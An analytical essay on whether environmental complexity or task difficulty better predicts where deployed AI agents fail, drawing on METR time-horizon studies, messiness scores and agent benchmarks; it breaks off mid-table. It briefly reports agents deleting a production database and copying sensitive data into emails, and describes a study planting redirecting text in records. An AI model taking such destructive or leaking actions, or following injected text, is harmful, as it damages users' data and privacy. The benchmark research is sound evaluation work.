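# Does environmental complexity or task difficulty better predict where deployed AI agents fail?

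## What does the claim say, and what would count as evidence for it?

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal over several steps by using tools, such as a web browser or a payment service. Agents have helped settle famous open problems in mathematics. They have also deleted a company's production database and managed a small vending business so badly that it failed, mistakes that a careful junior employee would probably avoid.

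One explanation is that agents fail more in complex environments than on difficult tasks. An agent proving a conjecture has a fixed problem and nobody trying to dissuade it, whereas customers can change their minds and a live database has other users. If this explanation is right, a company learns little about its agent by testing it on ever harder problems, and it should assign human supervisors to complex environments, even where the tasks look easy.

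But the explanation is too vague to test as stated. "Complicated", "hard" and "fail" can each mean several things, and some of those meanings make the explanation true almost by definition.

### Difficulty and environmental complexity

Task difficulty is how much skill or work a task demands in itself. Researchers usually measure it by the time a skilled person needs. If difficulty is instead measured by whether agents fail, it predicts failure trivially and already includes the environment's effects. *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts (2026)* points out that a task can register as difficult because it exceeds the agent's ability or because the environment rules out success.

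Environmental complexity covers features of the setting rather than the task. It has six parts, shown here for an agent paying a supplier's invoice.

| Part | Simple setting | Complex setting |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Number of parties | Only the user has a stake | The supplier, a manager and the bank each want something |
| Openness of the goal | "Pay invoice 114" | "Keep our suppliers happy" |
| Change during the task | The invoice stays as it is | A corrected invoice arrives halfway through |
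| Hidden information | One folder holds everything relevant | An old email thread holds the agreed discount |
| Irreversible actions | The user can cancel the payment | The money leaves at once |
| Adversaries | Nobody gains if the payment goes astray | A fraudster sends false bank details |

A party here is any person, organisation or other agent with goals of its own whose actions affect the outcome. A goal is open-ended when it has no fixed end point or complete specification of success.

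Half of the list is standard in AI teaching. An introductory AI course at the University of Basel classifies environments by whether they change while the agent deliberates, whether the agent can observe them fully, and whether other agents are present. The line between environment and task is less settled. The University of Miami course page *Environments and Problems* says that the environment can be considered part of the problem, but that separating the two makes the problem easier to understand.

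*Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper for OpenAI by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, separates goal complexity from environmental complexity. Goal complexity includes how challenging the goal would be for a human. Environmental complexity includes crossing several domains, involving several stakeholders, using several external tools and operating over long periods. Duration is also the usual measure of difficulty, so a researcher who includes it in both categories counts it twice. A result about open goals also supports the claim less clearly than a result about a discount buried in an old email, because "keep our suppliers happy" is arguably a different task from "pay invoice 114".

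Theorists tried to pin down the complexity of environments well before language-model agents existed. Hernández-Orallo (2013), in *Complexity distribution of agent policies*, started from Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that generates a given object. He compared the complexity of an environment with the complexity of the simplest policy (a rule for choosing actions) that earns the best possible score there, and proved that

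K(simplest best policy) ≤ K(environment) + K(number of steps) + a constant.

So an environment with a short description always has a best policy with a short description. An environment with a long description can have one too. For example, it could emit a stream of signals that no program could compress and reward the agent merely for copying each one. A short description also doesn't make an environment easy, since a player who knows the rules of chess still has to compute the best move. Hernández-Orallo found the bound too loose to use and measured difficulty through the policies instead. He tried this on four cellular automata, which are tiny worlds that evolve by fixed rules. The automaton with the most intricate patterns was the hardest when he required the top score, but the easiest when he accepted somewhat lower scores.

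Doctor, Task and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Defining a Domain Complexity Measure Across Domains*, divide domain complexity into intrinsic complexity, which exists whether or not an agent is present, and extrinsic complexity, which depends on the agent and its task. In one of their examples, a self-driving car on a real street has a far richer environment than a chess player, but that hardly matters if the car only has to move forward one yard. The environment did matter for an underwater vehicle whose planning software had worked in a simulator, where every change it perceived was a real change in the world. At sea, sensor noise broke that assumption, and the software could get stuck constantly replanning. The vehicle could carry out effectively no non-trivial task until engineers changed the software. Doctor and colleagues left open whether tasks in more complex domains are always harder,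 and whether difficulty can be studied independently of complexity.

There is, then, no general law that complex environments make agents fail. The claim has to be about particular features of the environment and particular agents, and only empirical evidence can settle it. Researchers also lack a common measure of complexity. *Agentic Environment Engineering for Large Language Models (2026)*, a survey, reports that some groups count rounds of tool calls, others add role permissions or irreversible steps, and others calibrate against human performance. The survey itself treats complexity as whether an environment has "appropriate difficulty", which conflates complexity with difficulty, and a test of the claim must keep the two separate.

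### Three meanings of failure

An agent can fail to finish a task, finish it on some attempts but not others, or cause harm whether or not it finishes.

An agent's average success rate can hide how reliable it is. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, ran each task five times and scored an agent's consistency on it as (2p − 1)², where p is the share of successful runs. An agent that always passes half of its tasks and always fails the rest gets a consistency of 1, while one that passes every task half the time gets 0. Both succeed on 50% of runs, but only the first can safely take over the tasks it is good at. Reliability in this sense means succeeding every time, across repeated tries and small changes.

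Across 15 models, Rabanser and colleagues found that two years of rising accuracy had brought only small gains in overall reliability. They also found no systematic relation between a task's difficulty and how well agents withstood disturbances such as tool faults, renamed fields and reworded instructions. This is only modest evidence against using difficulty to predict every kind of failure, because most models already handled the faults and renamed fields well, which left little variation for difficulty to explain.

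Task difficulty and environmental complexity cannot explain some of the unreliability in agents. *Capable but Unreliable (2026)* examines 515 model-task pairs in which the model succeeded on some runs and failed on others under identical conditions. Difficulty and environment may affect how often such runs fail, but they can't explain why one run failed and another succeeded, since they were the same for both.

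Harm follows yet another pattern. *LiveClawBench* (Long, Du and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 agents on 134 personal-assistant tasks, and in 12 of them deducted points for leaked data, destructive changes and similar damage even when the agent finished the job. Kimi-K2.7-Code had the best overall score but got 51.3 out of 100 on those safety cases, behind GLM-5.1 with 59.5. Twelve cases are too few for a firm ranking, but capable agents often did damage by gathering more context than they needed and copying sensitive details into emails or reports. Other agents worked out the right action but never sent the email, so they failed the task without harming anyone.

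A deleted production database is a realised harm because a real party suffered the consequence, while a leak inside a mock email service is a demonstrated weakness.

### Three versions of the claim

Let D stand for task difficulty and E for environmental complexity, and in the simplest case let each be either 0 or 1. The odds of failure are the number of failures per success, so a 10% failure rate means odds of 1 to 9. Odds suit this purpose because a probability cannot rise above 100%, while odds can grow without limit. The natural logarithm of the odds then gives a simple sum:

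log-odds(failure) = a + bD + cE + dDE

The constant a determines the failure rate of an easy task in a simple environment. The coefficient b is the effect of difficulty when the environment is simple, c is the effect of environmental complexity when the task is easy, and d is any additional effect of combining a hard task with a complex environment.

| Version | In words | b | c | d |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
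| Strong claim | Environmental complexity predicts failure and task difficulty adds little | near 0 | well above 0 | near 0 |
| Weaker claim | Environmental complexity predicts failure in addition to task difficulty | above 0 | above 0 | any value |
| Joint claim | Together they raise failure by more than their separate effects | any value | any value | above 0 |

A large b refutes the strong claim, but a small b supports it only if the tasks vary widely in difficulty. If every task in the sample took a skilled person about twenty minutes, difficulty would appear to predict nothing, however much it matters elsewhere. When a study measures D in hours and E as a count of complications, the sizes of b and c are not comparable. The researcher has to measure how much worse the predictions get when the model omits D and when it omits E.

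Contrasting the conjectures agents have solved with the errands they have botched compares hard tasks in simple settings (a + b) with easy tasks in complex ones (a + c). Even with proper failure rates instead of anecdotes, this comparison would show only that c is larger than b. Difficulty might still have a large effect, as the weaker claim allows, and d would remain unknown.

Whether a study appears to support the joint claim can depend on the scale it uses to measure failure. Suppose that in simple settings agents fail 10% of easy tasks and 40% of hard ones, so difficulty multiplies the odds of failure by six. Suppose a complex environment also multiplies the odds by six. If d is exactly zero, agents then fail 80% of hard tasks in complex settings. Someone who adds percentage points would expect 70% (10 plus 30 plus 30) and might conclude that the two factors reinforce each other, even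 though they don't on the log-odds scale. Those ten extra points may still matter to a company that pays for each failed run, so a study that reports an interaction should state its scale.

### How difficulty can pass for environment

Estimating c is difficult mainly because hard tasks and complex settings tend to occur together. In a hypothetical case where the environment has no effect, agents fail 10% of easy tasks and 40% of hard tasks in every setting. In this example, 80% of tasks are hard in complex settings, compared with 20% in simple ones.

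| Setting | Share of hard tasks | Calculation | Failure rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Complex | 80% | 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 10% | 34% |
| Simple | 20% | 0.2 × 40% + 0.8 × 10% | 16% |

Failure is more than twice as common in the complex settings. A researcher who left D out of the formula would conclude that complexity multiplies the odds of failure by about 2.7, even though the true multiplier is 1.

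The same error can also make a harmful environment look safer than a harmless one. Suppose a complex environment really doubles the odds of failure, but cautious managers send mostly easy work there, so that only 20% of tasks in complex settings are hard, compared with 80% in simple ones. Agents would then fail at about 26% of tasks in the complex settings and 34% in the simple ones.

Difficulty has already misled researchers in a neighbouring field, where they try to predict during a run whether an agent will fail. They commonly score predictors by AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen failed run gets a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen successful one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (Esfandyaridoulabi, Arkoh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that attempted two programming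 tasks ten times each, solving one nine times and the other once. A predictor that uses no information from the runs, and rates every attempt at the first task 0.1 and every attempt at the second 0.9, achieves an AUROC of 0.900 over all twenty runs but does no better than chance within either task.

On larger collections of runs, the same method reached up to 0.945, just above the 0.85 to 0.94 often reported for published monitors. Much of those monitors' scores may have come from recognising hard tasks rather than detecting trouble in progress. Esfandyaridoulabi and colleagues also cite Mehtiyev and Assunção's analysis of 9,374 coding runs. Among runs by a single agent, the failed ones were longer than the successful ones, but the relation often reversed when different agents were compared on the same task. A correlation between a feature and failure is therefore of little use as evidence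 unless we know what the researcher held fixed.

### Which evidence counts for most

The surest way to hold difficulty fixed is to run the same task in two environments. Lia and Dipta (2026), in *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents*, did this with 618 tasks in nine simulated apps. They kept each task's instruction and correct end state the same and added up to four hazards: a request from someone other than the user to change the task, text in a record meant to redirect the agent, a prompt to alter an app outside the task, and an error message that did not show whether an action had gone through. With every hazard present, the average pass rate of 16 models fell from 69.5% to 31.3%. Claude Fable 5.1 fell from 96.6% to 56.0%. Retrying barely helped. GPT-5.6 Sol passed 93% of the tasks without hazards in a single try, but 44% of those with hazards even when the best of four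 tries counted.

Lack of skill at the basic task cannot explain a drop like that. The result shows that c can be large, but not how large it is in ordinary use or how often deployed agents meet such hazards, because Lia and Dipta chose the hazards and made sure that agents could run into them. In nearly all the scenarios, they added a sentence to the instruction telling the agent to read the user's messages, which contained the hazards.

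Other matched experiments change one feature of the setting at a time. In *WorkWorlds*, Hua and Lian (2026) gave agents in a reconstructed pharmaceutical company either a few files that an expert had picked for the task or every file that the employee in that role could see, which meant 775 files for some roles. Agents met 76.7% of the grading criteria with the hand-picked files and 68.0% with all the files, a difference of 8.7 points (95% interval 1.0 to 15.6). The drop came from the search for evidence, because agents that found what they needed did about equally well in both conditions (82.7% with the hand-picked files and 84.2% with all of them). The experiment had only eight tasks, and agents did better with all the files on one of them.

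This experiment also shows a weakness in the usual measure of difficulty. A skilled person would presumably need longer with 775 files than with nine, so if researchers time people on the cluttered version, D will include the effect of the clutter and c will shrink even though the agent hasn't changed. Researchers should therefore time people on the plain version.

A comparison on a single task measures only the sum c + dD, so it cannot separate c from d. To test the joint claim, researchers have to make the same environmental change to easy and hard tasks and see whether it reduces performance more on the hard ones. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents (2026)* recommends this kind of crossed design for estimating interactions, along with random assignment, undisturbed control runs and a fixed budget.

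Regression across different tasks is the next strongest evidence. It covers a wider range of settings than matched pairs do, including ones that nobody could build twice. Its weakness is that the tasks differ in many ways at once. Long and colleagues labelled each of their tasks with complicating factors, such as an unstated goal or a change during the run. For the five best models, these factors accounted for 18.6% of the variation in scores between tasks, compared with 9.6% for subject area, leaving more than 70% unexplained. Tasks with an unstated goal scored 17.4 points lower than tasks without complicating factors.

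These figures suggest that the environment predicts failure better than subject area does, but subject area is not a measure of difficulty. The benchmark's "easy", "medium" and "hard" labels can't serve as an independent measure either, because they come from the scores of one of the tested models. Average scores also fell steadily as the number of complicating factors rose from zero to two, from 0.83 to 0.62 for the best models. This shows that the effects of complications add up, but the joint claim requires an interaction between difficulty and environment. Even if a regression uses human time as an independent measure of difficulty, c can include effects of difficulty that human time misses.

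Incident counts are the weakest evidence about failure rates because they usually omit the total number of runs or deployments. If customer-service agents had forty reported failures in a million runs and coding agents had four in ten thousand, the coding agents failed ten times as often despite having fewer reports. Knowing that an agent failed also doesn't establish why. *"LLM Agent Performance" Is Not a Single Evaluation Target (2026)* argues that distinguishing a model's failure from an environmental one requires logged observations and controlled comparisons, and news reports seldom supply either.

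Incident reports record actual harm, which a sandbox cannot produce, but this also biases them towards the claim. When an agent fails to prove a theorem, it wastes some computing time and nobody files a report. An agent's mistakes can hurt people only if it is connected to customers, money or live data, so harmful incidents would come largely from complex environments even if agents made mistakes at the same rate everywhere.

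## How well does task difficulty predict failure, and what does messiness add?

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has gathered the best evidence that task difficulty predicts failure. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) gave the same tasks to skilled people and to agents, and found that agents failed more often on the tasks that took people longer. They also found that "messiness", which overlaps heavily with environmental complexity, predicted failures that human completion time did not. But most of their tasks were fairly clean, and none required an agent to cooperate or compete with people or other agents.

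### From human time to a time horizon

METR's main measure is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. Kwa and colleagues calculated it from 170 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest tasks, identifying which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Making a program that tests trading strategies run 30 times as fast takes eight hours, and the longest tasks take 30 hours.

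The calculation has three steps.

1. Professionals with about five years of experience attempt the tasks. A task's human time is the geometric mean of the successful attempts, which gives one very slow attempt less influence than an ordinary average would. For 21 tasks the researchers estimated the time themselves.
2. Each agent attempts each task about eight times, and every run counts as either a success or a failure.
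3. For each agent, the researchers fit a logistic curve to the results. They give each task in a large family of similar tasks less weight, so that the family doesn't dominate.

The curve has the form

P(success) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where t is the task's human time, h is the agent's time horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the formula gives 50%. Written as log-odds, it becomes

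log-odds(failure) = β log t − β log h

METR's curve uses the previous section's formula, with the logarithm of human completion time as D and no term for the environment. It therefore shows how well difficulty alone predicts failure.

Kwa and colleagues found that the length of task a model completes 80% of the time was four to six times shorter than its 50% horizon. A hypothetical agent with a one-hour horizon and a fivefold gap has a β of about 0.86, and the curve predicts these results:

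| Human time | Predicted success |
| --- | --- |
| 2.4 minutes | 94% |
| 12 minutes | 80% |
| 1 hour | 50% |
| 5 hours | 20% |
| 25 hours | 6% |

Each fivefold increase in the time a task takes people quadruples the odds that an agent will fail. An agent's time horizon is measured in this human time, not in how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents typically finish several times faster than people when they succeed.

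### How good the predictions are

The logarithm of the time humans take to complete a task explained about 80% of the variation in models' average success rate across tasks, far more than Long and colleagues' complicating factors explained. But METR's tasks range from about one second to 30 hours, and human time would explain less over a narrower range. Models from GPT-4 onwards solved nearly all the tasks that take under a minute, and success dropped sharply on longer ones.

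In METR's tests of GPT-5, the time a task takes a person predicted the agent's average success rate well, but something else about the tasks determined which ones it could do. The agent had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes, the task length at which it was expected to succeed half the time. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If each of those tasks had been a coin toss, six runs would have all succeeded or all failed on only about 3% of them.

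For tasks that take a person between 2 and 30 minutes, human time hardly predicts how difficult agents will find them. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data on 228 tasks and 26 AI models. METR's model assumes that every doubling of human time makes a task harder for agents by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian let that amount vary, and estimated each task's difficulty for agents from the agents' results as well as from human time. In the 2-to-30-minute range, the relation was nearly flat, so a task that takes a person 25 minutes was barely harder for agents than one that takes three. Outside that range, it was close to METR's straight line. The flexible version predicted results on unseen families of tasks better than the straight-line version on all twelve measures they tried.

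Many office tasks, such as paying an invoice, probably take between 2 and 30 minutes. A study of only these tasks could make the strong claim look right, even though difficulty matters a great deal for a day's work.

The flat stretch may come from how METR times people. Kwa and colleagues watched recordings of 50 human attempts and found that, on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three-quarters of the time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. That time would be a poor measure of how hard the work itself was. The flat stretch mattered most for six models with horizons of 2 to 15 minutes. For the strongest models, the straight and bent curves are nearly the same.

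### What the curve can hide

The curve averages over many tasks, so it can hide large differences between them. Some researchers have still used it to infer what happens during a task. Ord suggested in 2025 that an agent faces a constant risk of failure for each minute of human time, so every agent has a half-life (recounted in Zhao 2026, *Within-task hazards of AI agents*). Later fits seemed to show that the risk falls as a task goes on.

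Zhao proves that the curve cannot support this reading. Suppose half of all tasks are clean, with a half-life of four hours, and half are messy, with a half-life of 15 minutes. The last column shows what a forecaster who assumed a single constant risk would predict from the 15-minute results.

| Human time | Success on clean tasks | Success on messy tasks | Success on all tasks | Forecast from one constant risk |
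| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 minutes | 96% | 50% | 73% | 73% |
| 1 hour | 84% | 6% | 45% | 28% |
| 4 hours | 50% | about 0% | 25% | 1% |

The risk is constant in every task, but it appears to decline because agents do much better on the long tasks than the forecast implies. Nearly all their successes on those tasks come from the clean half.

Zhao shows that a mixture of constant risks can produce any METR-style curve with β of 1 or less, that is, any curve whose 80% horizon is at most a quarter of its 50% horizon. The fourfold to sixfold gap that Kwa and colleagues found between the two horizons meets that condition. A curve with no term for the environment could therefore reflect a large environmental effect, but it could just as well reflect differences in subject matter or in how much similar material was in the models' training data.

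Repeated runs show whether an agent fails on the same tasks each time, which the curve does not. Nguyen and Fithian found that all of a model's runs on a task had the same outcome in 83% of cases, whereas a curve like METR's would predict about 60% if runs were independent. Zhao also cites an analysis by Merlet Echavarría, which found that tasks must be about 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the usual horizon for a model to have an even chance of succeeding four times out of four. They would have to be shorter still if failures were independent from run to run.

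Making a task longer can also lower accuracy on its first steps. In four experiments with two open models, Zhao doubled the number of steps and compared accuracy on the opening steps that both versions shared. Accuracy on those steps was lower in the long version every time. Much of the drop came from the longer lists that the models had to read in the prompt. The longer tasks therefore involved both more work and more reading, and the amount of reading looks more like a feature of the environment than of the task.

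### Human time already includes some of the environment

Difficulty predicts failure as well as it does partly because of how METR measures it. METR uses the time a task takes humans, mostly people new to the project, who spend some of that time learning things a regular employee already knows.

When Kwa and colleagues gave three models a handful of real issues from METR's own code, contractors' completion times predicted the models' performance better than those of the code's maintainers. The contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers. One issue required simple comments in ten Python files. The maintainers needed less than five minutes, a contractor needed about an hour and a half, and the models failed in all of roughly 30 runs. Judged by the maintainers' time, this is an easy task that agents inexplicably fail, but judged by the contractor's time, it is fairly hard.

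As with the cluttered files in Hua and Lian's experiment, using contractors' times means that some of the effect of hidden information is counted in D instead of c. But agents and contractors struggled for different reasons. The contractors often didn't know the tools, while the models knew them but had trouble with the wider context of the code.

In another test, Kwa and colleagues deliberately made an environment messier. The original task was to find a fact in a collection of research files. In the messier version, the folders had random numbers for names, the files had meaningless names, and the question no longer named the report that held the answer. The typical human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but OpenAI's o1 improved from 34% to 50%. In the original version, o1 often searched for the exact name in the question, "AR report", which didn't match the report's actual name, and then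 guessed. Without a name to search for, it looked through the files more broadly.

The test had only about a hundred runs, so chance may account for some of the improvement, but a change that more than doubled the time people needed did not make the task harder for the agent. Clutter can affect people and agents differently, so a measure of environmental complexity that relies on human intuition will sometimes get the direction of the effect wrong.

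### The messiness test

METR also tried to measure the complications directly in its March 2025 paper, which introduced the time horizon. Two contractors and a researcher judged whether each of 16 factors was present in a task, and the task's messiness score is the number of factors present. They left out tasks that take less than a minute. All but five of the factors correspond to parts of environmental complexity.

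| Part of environmental complexity | METR's messiness factors |
| --- | --- |
| Other parties and adversaries | Real-time coordination; opponents that exploit weak play |
| Openness of the goal | Scoring rules that the instructions don't fully state; unstated requirements that a useful answer must meet |
| Change during the task | An environment that changes even if the agent does nothing |
| Hidden information | A need to seek out information; no provided way to check answers; effects whose cause is hard to identify |
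| Irreversible actions | Mistakes that permanently lower the score; a state that is hard to reset; a limited resource that the agent can use only once |
| None of these | A novel situation; a need to modify oneself or one's tools; a need for lasting self-improvement; a real-life source; scoring that is not fully automatic |

Even the factors that match are only partly environmental. METR counts a task as having irreversible mistakes if a fairly weak professional would have more than a 20% chance of making one in the first half of the work. Whether a task meets that threshold depends on the professional's skill as well as on whether anyone can undo the damage.

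The average messiness score was 3.2 out of 16, and no task scored above 8. Kwa and colleagues estimate that writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15. Their test therefore covers only the cleaner half of the scale. Its tasks also almost never involve other parties, which leaves out much of what makes deployment complicated.

To separate messiness from length, the researchers predicted agents' success rate on each task from its human time, subtracted this from the actual rate, and compared the difference with the messiness score. The slope was −0.081, so each additional messiness factor was associated with a success rate about 8 percentage points lower than length alone predicted. For two tasks of the same length with scores of 2 and 5, the expected gap is about 24 points. A straight line is only an approximation, since eight factors would subtract 65 points, which is impossible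 for a task that might have had only a 40% chance of success.

Messiness accounted for a quarter of the variation that task length left unexplained (R² = 0.251). If length explains 80% of the variation across all tasks, that quarter is only 5% of the total. The share is probably higher among the tasks METR rated for messiness, because much of length's explanatory power comes from very short tasks, which were not rated. But three-quarters of the leftover variation has some other source, so we could not use messiness scores to predict with any confidence which of two equally long tasks an agent will fail.

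Both effects can also be expressed as changes in the odds of failure. For an agent with an even chance of success, the 8-percentage-point loss from one more point of messiness multiplies those odds by about 1.4. Making the task about one and a half times as long has the same effect, using the β of 0.86 from the earlier example. If those multipliers held throughout the rated tasks, going from the shortest task to the longest (one minute to 30 hours) would multiply the odds of failure by more than 600, while going from a messiness of 0 to 8 would multiply them by about 14. These figures are rough, but they count heavily against the strong claim for tasks of this kind and support the weaker claim that both matter.

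It is less certain how much of the slope reflects the environment itself. Kwa and colleagues picked factors they expected to hurt the models of the time, and they acknowledge that this probably exaggerates the relation. Errors in the human times could also exaggerate it. Longer tasks tend to be messier, so if human time understates how hard some long tasks are, part of the effect of that difficulty can be wrongly attributed to messiness. Such errors may be large. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, found that a systematic error as big as the typical difference between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

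The researchers fitted length before messiness, which creates a bias in the opposite direction because any effect the two share is attributed to length. In a simple linear case where their correlation is 0.5, this procedure recovers only three-quarters of messiness's true effect. The biases may partly cancel out, but we can't tell from these data by how much.

The test also provides no evidence about the joint claim. Tasks that were both long and messy had low success rates, but this would also happen if length and messiness each lowered success separately. METR had very few short, messy tasks with which to distinguish the two possibilities.

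### Newer models and tasks without quick feedback

Kwa and colleagues found that models improved at a similar rate on messier and cleaner tasks, although the messier tasks stayed harder throughout. On tasks of under an hour, success rose by about 40 percentage points on both the messier and the cleaner half between January 2023 and May 2025. They found no sign that progress on messy tasks had stalled, as it should have if messiness were a barrier that better models could not cross.

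These results cover models from GPT-4 to o3 and o4-mini, including the Claude 3 family up to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. All are now old, and Kwa and colleagues warned that adjustments for messiness would probably work less well for models released much later. Some of the problems they saw in 2025 came from agents failing to look for information or giving up early, which further training might well change.

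Task length has become much less of an obstacle since then. In METR's November 2026 report, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues put the horizons of public models at up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. Kwa and colleagues had measured a horizon of about 110 minutes for o3 and a doubling time of about seven months over 2019 to 2025. The two reports used different tasks, so their figures aren't exactly comparable, but horizons have clearly grown.

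If difficulty explains failure, an agent with a 27-hour horizon and the same slope (β = 0.86) should fail only about 2% of tasks that take a person 20 minutes. The true figure might be several times higher, because the slope comes from older models and the forecast is based on tasks with clear answers. Even so, if deployed agents fail a third of their 20-minute errands, the length of the errands is very unlikely to be the cause, and hazards like those in Lia and Dipta's simulated apps would be more likely.

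METR also tested models on tasks that require judgement and can't be scored quickly and automatically. Models did much worse on these, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), Newsroom America's summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. Models designed new AI evaluations, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues nevertheless found that models were improving on hard-to-score tasks too.

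Neither task involves a hostile party or a changing environment. They differ from METR's coding tasks mainly in having more open-ended goals and no reliable check, both of which are factors in the messiness score. The results therefore support part of the environmental explanation. They also suggest why agents can do so well in mathematics, where a proof checker can reject every bad attempt until the agent produces a good one.

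Models may instead be weak at judgement because they have had less practice at it. Developers can use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, far more easily where a computer can check the answer. If this explanation is right, the same environment would become easier as training improved. Two tasks are too few to decide between the explanations, especially when people grade one of them by whether they find it useful. In earlier work, METR found that the same agents look substantially worse when people assess their work as a whole than when an automatic test does.

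### Beyond METR's software tasks

The time a task takes humans may predict failure well in METR's suite partly because the tasks are alike. When METR repeated the analysis in other domains, it found similar exponential progress but very different horizons. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to span several orders of magnitude, so an agent's horizon on software tasks is weak evidence of the length of legal or office work it can do.

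In some domains, human time doesn't even rank tasks well by difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian point to METR's finding that human time correlated only weakly with success in understanding videos, and to a study by Mertens and colleagues that found the same for a broad range of economically relevant tasks. This weakens the case for difficulty, but it doesn't strengthen the case for the environment as much. A video doesn't change and involves nobody else, so an agent that misreads one has a problem with perception rather than with its environment.

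The writer Ramez Naam makes a stronger argument in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares estimates based on METR's horizons with data OpenAI and Google published about their own use of agents. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam attributes the gap to real work being far messier.

The 33-fold gap is hard to dismiss, and messiness may well account for much of it. But the gap is not a measure of c, because other differences could also contribute. Naam's estimates are partly extrapolated from a different index of model ability, and the companies' tasks differ from METR's in subject and in how people judge success, as well as in their surroundings. The human times also depend on how well the people supplying them know the context of the work. An experienced employee might finish in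 ten minutes what takes a newcomer two hours, and in Kwa and colleagues' own test with METR's code, this alone produced differences of up to 18 times.

### Turns, tools and distractors

Some benchmarks vary complication within a single suite, which avoids comparing entirely different domains. They usually measure it by counting turns, tools or agents, and it is often unclear whether a higher count means a more complex environment or just more work.

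In GuardianAgentBench, scores fell from 82.3 to 51.2 as the number of turns rose from one to seven. Length alone could produce this 31-point drop. If an agent had an 82.3% chance of getting each turn right and every turn had to succeed, it would complete seven turns only about 26% of the time. The agents did better than this simple calculation predicts. An added turn counts as environmental complexity if it brings something new from outside, such as a customer changing the order, and as task difficulty if it is just the next step of the same job.

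Scores in the same benchmark fell by about half as much, from 78.2 to 62.3, as the number of tools rose from one to seven. This drop is similarly ambiguous. If the agent needs only one of the seven tools, the other six add clutter without changing the job, but a job that needs all seven requires more decisions and knowledge, and would probably take a person longer too. Attributing the 16-point drop to the environment would require a test that adds tools without changing the work.

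A study of how web agents explore sites comes closer to separating environmental complexity from task difficulty. It found that both distractors and path length mattered. Distractors are mostly part of the environment, because they add nothing to what the agent has to accomplish. A longer path requires more steps, so it is closer to ordinary difficulty. Like METR's messiness test, the result favours the weaker claim over the strong one.

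OptAgent found that using several tools hurt performance more than coordinating several agents did. This result need not count against the environmental explanation, because agents working towards one user's goal don't have conflicting interests, even though coordinating them takes effort. An agent that coordinates well could still fail when a customer wants a refund that company policy forbids.

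## Does having to deal with people make the same task harder for an agent?

An agent usually does worse on a task when it has to work with a person to complete it. In two benchmarks from 2025, strong models scored roughly 15 to 28 percentage points lower when a simulated customer or colleague held some of the information or controls they needed. The best models have since closed the gap on one benchmark, but real people are harder to serve than most simulated ones.

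### The same repair with and without a customer

Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, has come closest to a matched experiment. Its first benchmark, τ-bench, tests agents on retail and airline requests from simulated customers, who can talk but can't do anything themselves. *τ²-Bench* (Barres, Dong and colleagues, 2025) added phone-support tasks in which the customer also has to act. The agent can look up accounts and change settings on the company's side, but only the customer can operate the phone. GPT-4.1 plays the customer and has 30 tools for actions such as turning off airplane mode.

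Barres and colleagues then compared two models on the same 114 tasks without a customer. The agent received a written ticket describing the problem and had all the tools, including those for the phone.

| Model | Working alone | Guiding a customer | Drop | Odds of failure multiplied by |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 | about 52% | 34% | 18 points | 2.1 |
| o4-mini | about 67% | 42% | 25 points | 2.8 |

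The faults and their repairs were identical, so the difficulty of the repair cannot explain the drop. But adding the customer changes more than one part of the environment. The agent has to work with a second party, loses direct control of the phone, and has to ask for facts that the ticket would have supplied. The customer wants the same outcome as the agent, so the drop reflects the difficulty of communicating and coordinating, not a conflict of interest.

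A language model plays the customer, so its mistakes could explain some of the drop. Reviewers read 50 of the phone-support conversations and found three (6%) in which the simulated customer made a mistake that prevented the agent from succeeding. At that rate, such mistakes would explain at most about 6 of the 18 or 25 points. The sample is small, so the true rate could be as high as 17%, but that is still less than either drop. The simulated customers in the retail and airline tasks made critical mistakes more often, in 12% and 13% of conversations.

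The experiment doesn't settle the joint claim, that difficulty and environment reinforce each other. Agents did worse on repairs that required more actions, and with a customer they completed almost none that required more than seven. The gap between the two modes was 30 to 40 points on short repairs but under 20 on long ones. The smaller gap seems to count against the joint claim, but if an agent already fails most long repairs, its success rate can't fall by many points. For example, if a customer lowered success from 90% to 55% on short repairs and from 15% to 2% on long ones, the gap would shrink from 35 points to 13, yet the odds of failure would rise about sevenfold on short repairs and almost ninefold on long ones.

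### Where a conversation can go wrong

In one task, the phone of a customer called John Smith has shown "No Service" for several hours. The phone is in airplane mode and its SIM card is out of place. The agent succeeded both alone and with the customer, but comparing the two runs shows where an agent could fail only when working with a customer.

| | Agent alone | Agent guiding the customer | What can go wrong |
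| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Asking | Reads the phone's full network status | Asks whether airplane mode is on and whether there are signal bars | The customer answers only the question asked |
| Explaining | Switches airplane mode off | Tells the customer to switch it off | The customer misunderstands or changes something else |
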